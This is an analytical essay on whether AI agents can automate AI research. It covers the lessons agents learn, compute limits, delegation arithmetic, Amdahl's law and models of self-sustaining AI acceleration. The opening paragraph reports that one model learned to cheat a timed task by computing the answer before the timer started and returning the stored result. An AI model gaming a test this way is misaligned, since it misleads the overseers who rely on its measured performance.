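Agents learn during a project, but they sometimes learn the wrong thing. When Li and colleagues had models write down lessons from one task and use them on another, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained most, because its lessons were to check its work and undo harmful changes. Opus 4.7 had learned to store results for reuse, and spent six rounds trying this on inputs that rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned to cheat. On a task that timed a calculation, it worked out the answer before the timer started and then returned the stored result.

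The last candidate is compute for experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers estimated that this 900-fold increase in thinking would speed up AI progress only 2 to 20 times, and most named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute.

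Some of the five interviewees expected that AI researchers would get much more out of the same compute by avoiding subtle bugs, stopping hopeless runs early and testing ideas at a smaller scale. But small tests have limits, and one researcher pointed out that training a model on human feedback works for large models but might not have improved GPT-2. The interviews took place in March 2024, and Forethought acknowledges that the sample was small and leaned towards people who expected fast progress.

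A shortage of compute is a poor explanation of why agents can't yet work alone. It slows research, and may well become the main constraint on AI companies, but researchers in a laboratory with few GPUs don't need somebody to correct them. The agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues failed even though they had compute left.

### What would full autonomy add?

A supervised agent can do without an ability if its supervisor has it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, people had chosen the problems and a program scored every version, so the agents needed little taste and did not have to check their own results. Greater reliability helps such an agent a great deal. Without the people and the program, though, it would also need taste and a way to check its results.

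An agent would also need all of these abilities in the same project. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent chooses a worthwhile question, carries out the experiments correctly and recognises whether the result is sound. If it does each of these 70% of the time, independently, 34% of its projects succeed. If it always carried out the experiments correctly, only 49% would succeed.

The main obstacle therefore depends on how much of the work people still do. An agent that succeeds more often saves people work when they choose the question and check the answer. If the agent has to do both itself, the main obstacle is any necessary ability missing from even its best runs, because it has no good run to repeat.

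### When does delegation save time?

An agent can be worth using long before it is fully autonomous. Suppose a task takes a researcher h hours by hand, and specifying it for an agent and checking the result takes c hours. The agent succeeds with probability p, and the researcher redoes every failure by hand. Delegating the task then takes c + (1 − p)h hours of the researcher's time on average. This is less than h when

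c < p × h

Delegating a six-hour task to OpenAI's agents, which have a 35% success rate, saves time if specifying the task and checking the result take less than 2.1 hours in total. The limit was about 47 minutes at March's 13% success rate.

The real limit may be higher, because failed attempts can still be useful. If a failed attempt saves the researcher half the work on average, the limit rises from 2.1 hours to about four. That may be one reason OpenAI's staff delegate so much to agents that usually fail at tasks of this length. But the calculation leaves out the harm from any failures the check misses.

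How much a more reliable agent helps depends on how long specifying and checking take. The table gives the speed-up for a six-hour task, measured in the researcher's own time:

| Agent's success rate | Speed-up if specifying and checking take 1 hour | Speed-up if they take 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 3.8 times | 7.1 times |
| 99% | 5.7 times | 19 times |
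| 100% | 6 times | 24 times |

As agents become more reliable, verification becomes the main limit. At a 35% success rate, the researcher spends most of their time redoing failed tasks, so quicker checking adds little. At 99%, they spend nearly all of it specifying tasks and checking results, and doing this in 15 minutes instead of an hour more than triples the speed-up.

### The work left to people

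Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan apply to AI research, also sets an upper limit on how much faster a whole project can go. Even if agents did their share a of the work instantly, the speed-up couldn't exceed

1 / (1 − a)

If people still do two weeks of a ten-week project, agents can make the project at most five times faster. If people do one week, the limit is ten times, and if they do half a working day, it is a hundred times. Once agents are very fast, speeding them up further barely shortens the project, while halving the work left to people doubles the limit.

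The limit applies to anything that extra thinking can't speed up, including experiments that take time to run. The researchers Forethought interviewed expected progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast with 900 times as much thinking. By the same formula, their estimates imply that about 5% to 50% of the time now spent on AI progress would remain.

A company can loosen the limit by hiring more people for the remaining steps, or by choosing projects that need less human judgment, such as raising a benchmark score. It may also tighten the limit unintentionally, because if agents produce ten times as many results, people have ten times as many to judge.

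### Could partial automation keep AI progress accelerating?

AI that speeds up AI research could produce better AI, which would speed up the research further. Cunningham and eight colleagues, mostly economists, ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

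Research makes algorithms more efficient, which means that a model of a given ability takes less compute to train. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

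Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points when effective training compute grows 2.7-fold, so the third number is about 6.5. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

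Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham's team considers the fourfold figure an overestimate. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

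The condition doesn't require full automation. Partial automation would be enough if it made research sufficiently more productive with each improvement in the models. The difficulty is that its effect may fade. In one version of the model, overall efficiency depends on two kinds of algorithm, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If the compute costs of the two add up, then

1 / overall efficiency = 1 / efficiency of the first + 1 / efficiency of the second

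Suppose both start at 2, so that overall efficiency is 1. If AI makes the second kind ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises to 1.8. Another tenfold improvement raises it only to 1.98, and no further improvement in the second kind can raise it above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first kind.

They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where they are hard to verify, such as designing a new architecture. If they are right, the steps that agents can't check would eventually hold back the ones they can. Full automation would remove this bottleneck, but research still might not accelerate, because new ideas could become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

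Higher revenue could strengthen the loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that automated research can offset diminishing returns because progress in one area of research makes other areas more productive, and because higher economic output pays for more research. The 15% threshold leaves out the effect of higher output, so the true threshold could be lower.

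All of these numbers are very uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine researchers, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, described their calibration as "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much of their research budget they spend on running agents, since Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this. An easier step would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
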